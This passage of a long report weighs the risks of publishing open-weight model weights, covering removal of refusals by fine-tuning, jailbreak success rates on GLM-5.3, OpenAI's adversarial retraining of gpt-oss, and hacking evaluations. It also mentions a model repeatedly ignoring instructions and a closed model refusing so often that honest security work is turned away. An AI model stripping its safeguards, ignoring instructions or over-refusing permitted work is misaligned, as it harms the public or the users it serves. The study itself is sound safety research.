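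A clinic that runs the model on its own computers doesn't get a fix until somebody there hears about the new version, downloads it and repeats the clinic's tests. If the model were as large as Muse Spark Open, the file would be about 816 gigabytes at one byte per weight and would take 18 hours to download over a 100-megabit connection.

Developers could make updating easier by having the programs that run models check for new weights and offer to install them, much as Firefox does with its own updates. A clinic would probably welcome the warning. It might also repair the model without waiting for the developer, as Hecker wanted Netscape's customers to be able to do with source code.

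But an updater wouldn't help with a flaw that lets people misuse the model. Firefox users install updates to protect themselves from other people, whereas someone who has found a way to get a model's help with a poison will keep the old version because the new one refuses. Getting the repair for the dosage flaw to 80 per cent of users would be a considerable success, but the same uptake might achieve very little for the poison flaw, because the 20 per cent who didn't update would include the people the developer was worried about.

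OpenAI could restore the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* points out that the company could not have recalled its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month. A developer can make a bad model harder to find by taking it off the main download sites, but this doesn't affect the copies people already have.

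### Copies and descendants

Most open-weight models reach the public through Hugging Face, a website for sharing them. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there and counted more than 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. Far fewer copies are in use, since one company's servers may download the same model many times and people delete models they no longer want. Download counts also can't show how long an old version stays in use, because a model on somebody's own computer doesn't send usage data to anyone. Some models stay in use for years. GPT-J came out in 2021, and researchers were still experimenting on it in 2025.

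Many models on Hugging Face are modified versions of other models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) mapped 1.86 million models on the site and gives the example of IBM's Granite 3.1, which has 146 descendants. People also modify the descendants, and according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), 7 per cent of downloads are of models that have been modified at least twice.

If IBM found a flaw in the original, it could correct only the original. The maker of each descendant would have to repeat their fine-tuning on the new version, or add IBM's correction to their weights and test whether the combination still worked. If the makers of 80 per cent of the 146 descendants did so, about 29 would still have the flaw, along with anything built on them. Tse and colleagues warn that nobody can guarantee that the makers of descendants will adopt a fix.

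Developers may at least be able to find some of the descendants. Researchers have worked out models' family trees from the weights alone, and they have statistical tests for whether two models were trained independently. IBM could use such methods to identify public models that need the repair and write to their makers, but it couldn't find private ones.

Software also spreads in modified versions. Android phones, for example, run a modified Linux, and *Aftershock* (2026) found that Linux fixes reach them too slowly to keep pace with automated attacks. But a phone maker can usually update the phones it has sold, so flaws can still be fixed, though slowly.

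### Safeguards on the server and in the weights

A closed model's filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so somebody who downloads the weights gets neither. The developer can also publish its filters. Tse and colleagues think this is worth doing because filters prevent accidents, deter people with little skill and give honest companies something to build on. But a filter is a separate program, so the person running the model can leave it out.

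The model's trained refusals do come with the weights, but fine-tuning can undo them. *Open Technical Problems* reports that people have already made thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Most users don't need to know how to do this, because once one skilled team has removed the refusals and uploaded the result, anyone with a suitable computer can download it.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that a developer judge an open-weight release by what a skilled, well-funded group could get the model to do after modifying its weights. A closed model can reasonably pass with more dangerous underlying abilities because its developer can keep the safeguards in place. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that the difference between a model with and without its safeguards grows with model size. If so, refusals that are good enough for a small model may be a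 poor guide to the safety of a large one.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model not to output dangerous information it has learned. Developers can instead try to keep the model from learning that information by removing it from the data before training starts.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. A quick search for suspicious terms cleared most documents, and a trained classifier then examined the rest. They trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, with and without filtering. The filtered models did much worse on questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and about as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

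The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning the models on up to 300 million tokens of related text, in 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. The filtered models resisted relearning it for more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after training. Filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training, but it also removed many harmless documents.

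This is the most encouraging result for anyone who wants to publish weights safely, because the protection doesn't depend on users leaving the model unmodified. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available. Filtering does have several limits.

One limit of filtering training data is that a model can still use information it never learned. When O'Brien and colleagues gave a filtered model a passage containing the answer to a question, it could answer the question. Someone could therefore supply the missing information by connecting the model to a search engine or giving it a textbook. Human experts are better than beginners at finding and using technical material, and a filtered model may likewise be worse at this than an unfiltered one, but *Open Technical Problems* notes that nobody had tested this directly in large models.

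Muse Spark Open also has about 118 times as many weights as the models in the experiment. A larger model may learn more from the few dangerous documents a filter misses, and it may work out dangerous facts from harmless ones. OpenAI's researchers tried filtering with gpt-oss and found it ineffective, so the details of the method seem to matter. A developer may not learn that its filter failed until the end of a long training run, when the only complete fix is to start again.

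Filtering also suits some subjects better than others. A general-purpose model can probably do without much of the specialised biology in the experiment, but it needs programming. A filter that kept GLM-5.3 from learning to attack software would have removed much of what people wanted the model for.

### Training a model to resist changes

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. One way is to simulate the attack during training. Let *w* be the model's weights and *A*(*w*) the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them. *U* measures the model's errors on ordinary tasks, and *H* measures its errors on harmful ones. The developer then looks for weights that make this as small as possible:

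*U*(*w*) − *c* × *H*(*A*(*w*))

The first term rewards the model for doing ordinary work well. The second rewards it for still being bad at harmful work after the attack, and *c* sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. If *c* is too low, the protection is weak, but if it is too high, the model gets worse at ordinary work.

The method prepares the model for the attacks in *A*, but a real attacker can choose a different one. This seems to happen in practice. Papers that propose a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. *Open Technical Problems* finds that when other researchers attack the same defences, the best last only several hundred training steps. The gap is smaller than it looks, because a single step usually uses many examples (300 steps of 32 examples each would use 9,600). But the defences that last longest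 tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Tse and colleagues are similarly cautious about "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. They cite studies in which unlearning mostly hid the knowledge, and a little further training on unrelated material restored it. Leaving a subject out of the training data protects a model better than unlearning it afterwards.

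Even the results for filtered data look less impressive given how little an attacker might have to spend. *Open Technical Problems* points out that thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding good training material could be a bigger obstacle than paying for the computing, but researchers don't know how much bigger. The survey concludes that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make removing them burdensome, which may be enough to stop casual attackers.

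### Releasing in stages

A developer can't withdraw weights once they are published, so it has a strong reason to find flaws beforehand. In a staged release, the developer hosts the model on its own servers, opens it to a small group and then a larger group, and publishes the weights only if nothing alarming happens. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 over two weeks.

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI sorts models into three zones:

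- Green: the risk is broadly acceptable even if people modify the model, so the developer can publish the weights with ordinary documentation and a way to report problems.
- Yellow: the risk is tolerable only with further measures, so the developer should release the model in stages, limit downloads to approved users or keep it on a server while it decides.
- Red: the model crosses a line set for a particular danger, such as biological weapons, and the developer should suspend the release.

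The framework recommends the heaviest testing, including an outside audit, for an open-weight model that overtakes the best closed ones, and lighter testing for models well behind them. It also advises developers to look back over several releases, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one.

This is sensible advice, and notably, a company that publishes its best models endorsed it. But the framework recommends an overall judgment about the model, its likely users and how well society could cope, instead of a fixed test for each. So a company that wants to publish a doubtful model could probably argue that it belongs in the green zone.

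David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Before releasing a model's weights, a developer should at least try to remove its safeguards and test what it can do without them. *Open Technical Problems* lists gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

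The survey also covers technical halfway steps that a developer could take before a full release. The developer could publish most of a model's layers and keep the rest on its server. Because nobody could run the whole model without that server, the developer could still cut people off. But the model would be slow, since every word it produced would require messages to and from the server, and an attacker might be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Another idea is to publish the model in encrypted form and have the developer prepare each input. Current methods can do this for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than gpt-oss-120b has.

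### Broken closed models and careful hosts

Defenders of open weights can fairly reply that people also defeat the safeguards on closed models. Some do it with prompts, and Tse and colleagues acknowledge that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's servers can override its refusals. Even if the developer later fixes the flaw, it can't take back a dangerous answer the model has already given.

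According to Zhang, the developer of a closed model can respond to a flaw by updating its filters, withdrawing access, monitoring use or shutting the model down. Once the developer blocks a prompt that exploits the flaw, that prompt stops working for everyone. With an open-weight model, the prompt still works on old copies for as long as anyone keeps them.

The other reply is that most people can't run the largest open-weight models at home, so they use companies that host them. Those companies can add filters, check accounts and install a corrected version for all their users. Tse and colleagues regard hosts and download sites as the main places where anyone can still control a model after its release. For flaws that hurt the user, such as giving the wrong dosage, a good host makes an open-weight model almost as easy to repair as a closed one.

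Hosts are much less useful against people who want to exploit the flaw. A closed developer makes one decision for all its users, or a few with its partners. Dozens of companies may host the same open model, so a customer turned away by one can try another. A well-funded group can rent computers and run the model without a host. Download sites can remove models that break their rules, but people upload modified copies, which often lack the original restrictions.

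The framework also considers what to do if a developer publishes a model and then discovers that it belongs in the red zone. By then the developer can't suspend the release, so the response has to come from hosts, download sites and the people who defend whatever the model could be used to attack.

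## What a release gives to people who mean harm

A criminal who downloaded Netscape's source code in 1998 could search it for a mistake, but then had to write a program that exploited the mistake and get people to open a page containing it. The attack worked only against Netscape's browser. A model's weights, however, are already a working tool. Someone who downloads a capable model can ask it to find mistakes in anyone's software and write programs that exploit them.

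Most of the worries in 1998 about what outsiders would do with Netscape's code were not about crime. The US government didn't want strong encryption to go abroad. Netscape feared that companies would use its work and contribute nothing back, and Hecker considered what would happen if Microsoft took the code and improved it. Somebody could also have built a copy of the browser that recorded passwords and passed it off as Netscape's. The licence gave nobody the right to use the company's name, but that would probably not have stopped a thief.

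Netscape's source release seems to have done little harm. Australian programmers restored the strong encryption that had been removed from the code, but this protected the people who used it. Microsoft won the browser market with its own closed browser. No well-known attack seems to have come from the published source. That is weak evidence that publishing it was safe, because few people used a browser built from that code and the project soon replaced most of it.

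### Measuring what a release adds

A release's marginal risk depends on what people can already do without it. A model that explains how to pick locks adds little to the danger of burglary if every library has a book on the subject. Zhang calls this idea central to many analyses of AI risk, but warns that their results can mislead because people often struggle to agree on what to compare the new model with.

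Suppose 1,000 unskilled people each try to break into a company's network with the help of a new open-weight model, and 70 succeed. The table uses invented numbers to show how the model's contribution depends on how many would have succeeded without it.

| What the attackers could use before | Successes before | Successes the new model adds |
|---|---|---|
| No AI tools | 20 | 50 |
| The best open-weight model already published | 60 | 10 |
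| A closed model whose safeguards fail | 90 | 0 |

A critic of the release could cite the first row and the model's developer the last, and the arithmetic would be correct in both cases. A decision about publishing should use the best tool attackers can already get as the baseline. If the closed model's safeguards hold, that tool is the older open-weight model, and the release adds ten successful break-ins. If the safeguards fail, attackers can already use the closed model, and the release adds none. So the better other companies guard their closed models, the more harm a new open-weight model can add.

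The first row isn't zero, because people broke into networks long before language models existed. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) noted that researchers could already find many of the bugs that advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos were finding. But those researchers are experts, and a model that saves an expert a week may let a beginner do something they couldn't do at all without it. Zhang therefore wants developers to describe the assumed attacker before testing, including the attacker's skill, prior knowledge, money and time.

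The models that attackers can already use also improve quickly. The British government's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well at hacking tasks as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, but was still well behind the best closed American models. Kimi K3 then overtook it, scoring 32 per cent when CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn real flaws into working attacks. Releasing a model with GLM-5.2's abilities would have added something to what attackers could do in June, but much less once they could download K3.

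### OpenAI tries to make gpt-oss dangerous

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers studied how much harm someone could do with it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected to the usual practice of reporting how often a model refuses harmful requests. That practice tests the model as published, but a determined attacker will change it first.

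They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch. They then played the attacker, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

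The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained versions of the model for two dangerous fields, biology and computer security.

For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web and gave it specialist questions to practise on. Most of the test questions were harmless in themselves. Some, for example, were about finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, which someone making a weapon would also need to do. The retrained version beat human experts on one test where the published version had scored zero because it refused to answer. It still did worse than the experts at correcting faulty procedures.

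The researchers compared this version with o3, a closed OpenAI model. The retrained gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own tests and lower on the others. On four more tests, which the non-profit SecureBio helped run, gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on average. It scored roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, when both could search the web.

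The security training, which used 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, achieved much less. The model's score on the hardest puzzles rose only slightly, and the rise could have been chance. On simulated computer networks, every model scored zero unless the researchers gave it hints. Gpt-oss failed mostly because it managed its time badly, used its tools clumsily or gave up on a promising approach, and practice at hacking didn't fix these problems.

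An attacker can also have the model try again when it fails. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries at each professional-level puzzle to solve three quarters of them. That many tries might be practical for a well-funded group searching a program's code on its own machines, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a company's live network.

The study answered two questions for OpenAI. The first was whether gpt-oss crossed a fixed threshold that OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model did not reach High in either field. The second question was whether gpt-oss went much further than other open-weight models.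 On most biology tests, the researchers found that at least one of them already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss before its dangerous training. They concluded that the release might slightly increase what people could do in biology but that its marginal risk was small. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

The comparison with o3 is the weaker part of the case. For the biology tests, the researchers used a special version of o3 that didn't refuse harmful requests, to represent the most an attacker could get out of o3 by using deceptive prompts or splitting a harmful question into innocent-looking parts. A real attacker would probably have got less, so the comparison may understate what gpt-oss added. The comparison with open-weight models errs in the other direction, because the researchers didn't give DeepSeek, Kimi or Qwen the same dangerous training,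 which would probably have improved their results and made gpt-oss stand out less.

OpenAI was judging a product it wanted to release, so readers should be somewhat wary of the conclusion. But the researchers published their method and its weaknesses, including small training sets and fairly simple tools, and consulted outsiders. The study seems a sound basis for the decision OpenAI made in 2025.

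OpenAI's study is a poor basis for decisions about later models. Wallace and colleagues expected in the study that even small open models might eventually reach High capability. In biology, Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests couldn't rule out meaningful help to beginners making weapons. In February 2026, according to Zhang, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that its closed model Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately funded state weapons programme. Four months later, AISI found the open-weight model GLM-5.2 about as good as Opus 4.6 on some hacking tasks. AISI's comparison didn't cover biology, but if open-weight models are catching up there at a similar rate, a developer repeating OpenAI's study now might get a much more worrying result.

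### Anthropic's report on GLM-5.3

In August 2025 no model in OpenAI's study could complete an attack on a simulated network without hints. A year later Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which it had trained to find security flaws through practice in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic published its assessment, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which examined what the model could do and how easily someone could get it to do harmful things. The assessment found that GLM-5.3, like Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, was very good at building complete attacks on software without human help. Blanco (2026), on the blog of the web hosting company Donweb, reports 50 working attacks in 410 attempts for GLM-5.3 and 56 for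 Mythos Preview. If both models had 410 independent attempts, their success rates were about 12 and 14 per cent, a difference small enough to be chance.

In simulated attacks, Anthropic's researchers tested the safeguards with simple techniques for getting around a model's refusals. These worked on GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 per cent of the time, and never on the safeguarded Claude models. Even the lowest rate would hardly slow an attacker, because if tries are independent, the chance that at least one of three works is about 95 per cent (1 − 0.36³). Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased what malicious people could do, but added that the same abilities could help defenders.

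Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so a report that calls a free competitor dangerous is good for its business. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants more open American models, and his company sells the chips that people need to run them. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) contrasts Huang with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and notes the money at stake. Given these interests, it makes sense to ask which of the report's findings others have confirmed.

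Other evaluations support the finding about ability. Fasano and colleagues cite a CAISI assessment, published twelve days before theirs, that also ranked GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. Irregular, a security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model, though GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models (AsiaOne, *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, 2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions.

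Z.ai's own scores suggest a less capable model. Baptista and Chen reported in August that Z.ai scored GLM-5.3 at 84.5 per cent for finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5. For turning flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. In a six-hour test, GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-building tasks, while Mythos 5 completed 247. These figures don't contradict Anthropic's, because Fasano and colleagues compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview.

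GLM-5.3 can still do harm even though it trails Mythos 5. Anthropic lets only vetted organisations use Mythos, so most criminals can't use it instead. Their realistic alternatives to GLM-5.3 were weaker open-weight models, such as Kimi K3, or closed models whose safeguards they had to defeat. OpenAI could argue that gpt-oss added little because other open-weight models were about as good, but Z.ai couldn't argue this about hacking, since GLM-5.3 was the best model for it that anyone could download.

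The comparison of safeguards needs more care, because Anthropic knew its own defences when it tested them and no outsider has repeated that test. It does have some independent support. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which the earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks it received. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. A model that refuses that often will also turn away some people doing honest security work.

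Stronger refusals in GLM-5.3 would have helped against beginners, but a skilled attacker could have trained them away, as OpenAI's researchers did with gpt-oss. Filters on Anthropic's servers also protect Claude. So Z.ai could have removed part of the difference Anthropic found by training the model better, but the rest comes from publishing the weights at all.

### The replies

Z.ai had defended its release in August, before Anthropic's report. It said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. It had also held back the weights until security partners tested the model. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, thought this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety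 as its reason for delaying weights, and took it as a sign of more sophisticated risk management.

That is real progress, but the training is the only protection Z.ai listed that comes with the download. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary restrictions with the lasting ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their models most capable of attacking software.

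Lambert answered Anthropic on October 6, pointing out that more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco reports that Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. In April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Lambert had complained that critics of open models were lumping together too many unknowns.

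He is right that the quiet month is evidence that GLM-5.3 is not seriously dangerous, but the evidence is weak. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it is. Suppose also that a dangerous model would have a 30 per cent chance of causing a publicly attributed attack within the month, and a harmless one no chance. After a month without such an attack, their estimate should fall to 0.35/0.85, or about 41 per cent. Someone who had expected disaster within days should lower their estimate by more.

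The figure of 30 per cent is a guess, and it could easily be too high. Victims may take months to discover a break-in, and even then they may not learn which model the attackers used. Criminals also use closed models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas that include hacking, fraud and biology. The public record covers misuse of closed models better because Anthropic can examine what people do on its servers, but Z.ai can't see what they do with a copy of GLM-5.3 on their own computers.

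### Do defenders gain as much?

Defenders can download the same weights and find flaws in their own software before criminals do. This is probably the best argument for releasing a model with hacking skills. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that the security company Graphistry tested GLM-5.2 and called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the standard of the best closed models. A bank that isn't allowed to send its code to another company's servers can search that code for flaws with a model on its own machines. A security researcher can do the same when a closed model keeps refusing to help.

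But the benefit to defenders also has to be compared with what they could do without the release. Many of them can already use a closed model, which is usually a little better, and honest organisations can pass the identity checks that criminals would rather avoid. An open-weight release mostly saves these defenders money and trouble, while it may give criminals an ability they couldn't get any other way. The defenders who gain most are those the closed developers turn away or can't serve, such as small software projects and people in countries where the companies don't operate. Nobody seems to have counted how many of them use open-weight models for security.

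Zhang also notes that experts in early polls lean towards thinking attackers have the advantage, at least in the short term. That advantage may shrink if defenders use the models to find and fix old flaws, as Mozilla is trying to do with Firefox. Defenders have less hope of this in biology, because the human body can't be patched like software.

The other public benefit of a release is that it spreads power. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change thinks the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. This is a reason to accept some marginal risk, but it applies more strongly to a model's ability to help a small company compete than to its ability to break into that company's computers.

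### "Somebody else will release it anyway"

A developer that admits its model is dangerous can still argue that publishing it makes no difference, because a competitor will soon publish one just as good. Uren (2026) argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over Anthropic's limits on Mythos moot. That week, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had urged organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks.

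The argument can be true for one developer. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and publishing any of them would cause total harm *H*. Once one is public, the others add nothing. If each of the other four will publish with an independent probability *q*, the first developer's release matters only if all four hold back, so the harm it can expect to add is

*H* × (1 − *q*)⁴

If *q* is 0.5, that is about 6 per cent of *H*, and a developer might reasonably decide that holding back isn't worth the lost business. If *q* is 0.1, it is about 66 per cent.

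If every developer reasons this way, each concludes that the others will publish and so publishes too, and *q* rises to 1. Each of the five can then calculate correctly that its own release added nothing, yet the public suffers all of *H*. The releases that each developer took as given happened partly because the others used the same argument. A developer that relies on this argument should at least ask how many of its competitors are publishing because they expect it to publish.

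Small increases in risk cause a related problem, even when developers release at different times. Say each new model adds ten successful break-ins per thousand attempts beyond the last one, and each developer judges ten to be acceptable. After five releases there are 50 more per thousand, although nobody approved an increase of 50. Wallace and colleagues warned about this at the end of their study, and advised developers to consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk. Without a limit on absolute risk, a developer can justify almost any level of danger through a series of small increases. OpenAI's High threshold included such a limit.

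Even if criminals would get a capable model anyway, they would usually get it later, and that delay can be valuable. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview about five months before its report on GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues write that during that time, the organisations Anthropic trusted with the model found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. This figure is Anthropic's account of its own programme. It also overstates the protection, because a flaw is still dangerous until somebody fixes it. But if those organisations fixed even a fair share of the flaws before criminals had a comparable model, the limits on access were worth having, and Uren was too quick to call the debate moot.

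Few organisations can train a model as strong as GLM-5.3, so each one that holds back has a noticeable effect on what criminals can get and when. One company's restraint won't stop a competitor that is determined to publish, and it may gain only a few months, during which the company will lose customers. But because there are so few suppliers, the argument that a competitor will publish anyway is weaker for leading AI developers than it would be in a market with hundreds. It is weakest for the developer about to publish the most dangerous model yet, because nobody else has released an equivalent.

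### Harm to the public and harm to the developer

A release can harm the public without harming the developer much. Suppose an attack carried out with a downloaded model costs a hospital $100 million, and the hospital has a 2 per cent chance of winning the full amount from the developer in court. The developer's expected liability is $2 million, a fiftieth of the harm. The hospital's chances might well be poor, because it would probably have to show which model the attackers used and that they couldn't have done the same damage with another one. The developer's defence would then be that its model added little marginal risk, and competitors' releases would strengthen that defence. A licence that disclaims responsibility would help the developer less, since the hospital never agreed to it.

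The developer of a closed model may face harder questions about the same attack. It has records of what the attackers asked, so a court could demand to know when its staff noticed and why they didn't act sooner. Those records also let it close the attackers' accounts and improve its filters. Publishing weights could therefore reduce a company's legal exposure, but the company would also know less about the misuse and could do less to stop it.

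A release can also hurt its developer without harming the public. Z.ai may lose customers because of Anthropic's report even if nobody ever commits a serious crime with GLM-5.3, and the report gives American politicians who already distrust Chinese models another reason to restrict them. Any new rules could apply to developers that test their open-weight models thoroughly, not just to the careless one that provoked them.

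Fear of scandal makes some companies more careful, but it works best on those with a reputation to lose and attentive customers. When Netscape shipped a browser with a security hole, the people at risk were its own users, who could complain to the company or switch to Internet Explorer. A hospital attacked with the help of an open-weight model may never have been the developer's customer, in which case it can't respond by switching to a competitor.

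## Releasing an old product, and who maintains it afterwards

Netscape published code that it still planned to build its next product from. Some AI developers instead publish a model's weights only after they have replaced the model. They lose fewer customers this way, and it seems safer, because by then people can often download something about as good. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has followed this pattern since 2024, though less reliably than Musk promised.

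### xAI's old models

On March 17, 2024, xAI published the 314 billion weights of Grok-1, which uses a quarter of them at a time. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) describes this as the raw model from the end of its first stage of training, in October 2023, before any training to hold a conversation. It therefore had none of the refusal training a finished chatbot would have. The Apache licence allowed almost any use, but running the model required expensive equipment. In *Grok-1 code and model weights release* (2024), Willison put the download at 318 gigabytes and thought the model would probably need 320 gigabytes of graphics memory.

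In August 2025 xAI published a model that Musk calls Grok 2.5 but that is listed as Grok 2 on its download page. By then xAI had already released Grok 3 and Grok 4. Musk described the newly published model as the company's best of the previous year, according to Jiang's *Elon Musk's xAI joins open-source AI race against China*. This time xAI published a finished model, under its own licence, which limits commercial derivatives, according to Outlook Business' *Elon Musk's xAI Open-Sources Grok 2.5*. The European Open Source AI Index's entry, *Grok 2*, lists no training data, training code or base weights.

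Musk also promised to publish Grok 3 in about six months. In February 2026, when the six months were up, someone asked on X whether xAI would do it, and Musk answered "Yes". TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model* (2026) treated this as fulfilling the pledge, but Musk had only repeated the promise. A year after the original promise, xAI had still not published the weights, according to Daily News' *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open-sourcing Grok 3*. That page is a weak source because it only summarises a Reddit discussion, but a release would have been hard to miss.

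xAI has meanwhile withdrawn both Grok 3 and Grok 4 from service, according to *xAI models*, a list based on the company's release notes. Customers can no longer rent Grok 3 from xAI, and they can't download it either. The Grok models also have a new owner, since PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) describes Grok 4.5 as a SpaceX product. Musk runs SpaceX too, so the change is a poor excuse for dropping the promise.

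The company can publish things quickly when it wants to. In July 2026 users discovered that its programming tool, Grok Build, could upload everything in a folder, including one user's password database. *xai-org/grok-build, now open source* (Willison, 2026) records that the company released the tool's whole source code about a day later. Meta, by comparison, took about nine weeks to keep its promise to publish Muse Spark Open. Researchers who want to study an old model should not count on its release until they can download the model.

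### Does age make a release safe?

The safety argument for waiting depends on marginal risk. Suppose a model scores *S* on a capability test, and the best open-weight model *t* months later scores *O*(*t*). Publishing the first model's weights then adds roughly *S* − *O*(*t*) to what people can do, or nothing once an open-weight model has caught up.

Epoch AI estimated how fast open-weight models catch up with closed ones, using an index that combines many tests into one score. Between January and May 2026, the best closed model led the best open-weight one by 8 points on average, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The open-weight models were about four months behind, slightly more than the three months Epoch had found for 2023 to 2025.

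Mozilla arrived at a similar figure, 4.4 months, from the length of the tasks models can complete. It estimated that this length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so a lag of 4.4 months means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long (2^(4.4/5.5)).

If open-weight models close an 8-point gap in four months, they gain 2 points a month. A developer that publishes its leading model immediately releases one that is 8 points ahead of the best open-weight model. If it waits four months, its model only matches the best open-weight model, and after a year it is 16 points behind.

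But Epoch counts an open-weight model as having caught up once the older closed model is no longer significantly better. If the open-weight model has to score higher, catching up takes six months. Open-weight models then gain only 1.33 points a month, and the closed model still leads by 2.7 points after four months. The table compares both estimates with what would have happened if OpenAI had published GPT-5, which it released as a closed model in August 2025.

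| When the developer publishes | Typical leading model, if catching up takes four months | Typical leading model, if it takes six months | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 8 points ahead | 8 points ahead | 4.2 points ahead of Qwen3-235B |
| After four months | Level | 2.7 points ahead | 3.5 points ahead of DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| After a year | 16 points behind | 8 points behind | At least 1.6 points behind, since Kimi K2.6 had passed it |

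GPT-5 lost little of its lead in the first four months. The 3.5-point difference is within the index's margin of error, but it shows why a developer shouldn't use the average as the waiting period for every model. Waiting a year looks much safer than waiting four months.

The lag also depends on the ability. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at six to seven months for hacking. A developer that published a leading hacking model after four months would therefore give criminals its abilities two or three months earlier than open-weight models would have. Epoch also thinks the general estimate may be too low, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests that aren't public and because companies don't release some of their best closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed models tend to be more robust than open ones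 with similar scores. If so, publishing an old closed model could add to the abilities available to the public even when an open-weight model has the same score.

Models don't become less capable with age, so one that can guide a beginner through making a poison will still be able to in ten years. The marginal risk of releasing it falls only if other developers publish models that can do the same, or if people get better at defending themselves. If every developer of strong open-weight models stopped publishing tomorrow, a closed developer that waited a year to release its model would add almost as much risk as if it had released it immediately.

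Attacks also get cheaper over time. Mozilla reports that the price of running the cheapest model of roughly GPT-4's ability fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or about threefold a year. At that rate, a search for software flaws that costs $10,000 today would cost about $3,400 next year. If a developer publishes a model because an attacker would need hundreds of expensive tries, it should allow for falling prices.

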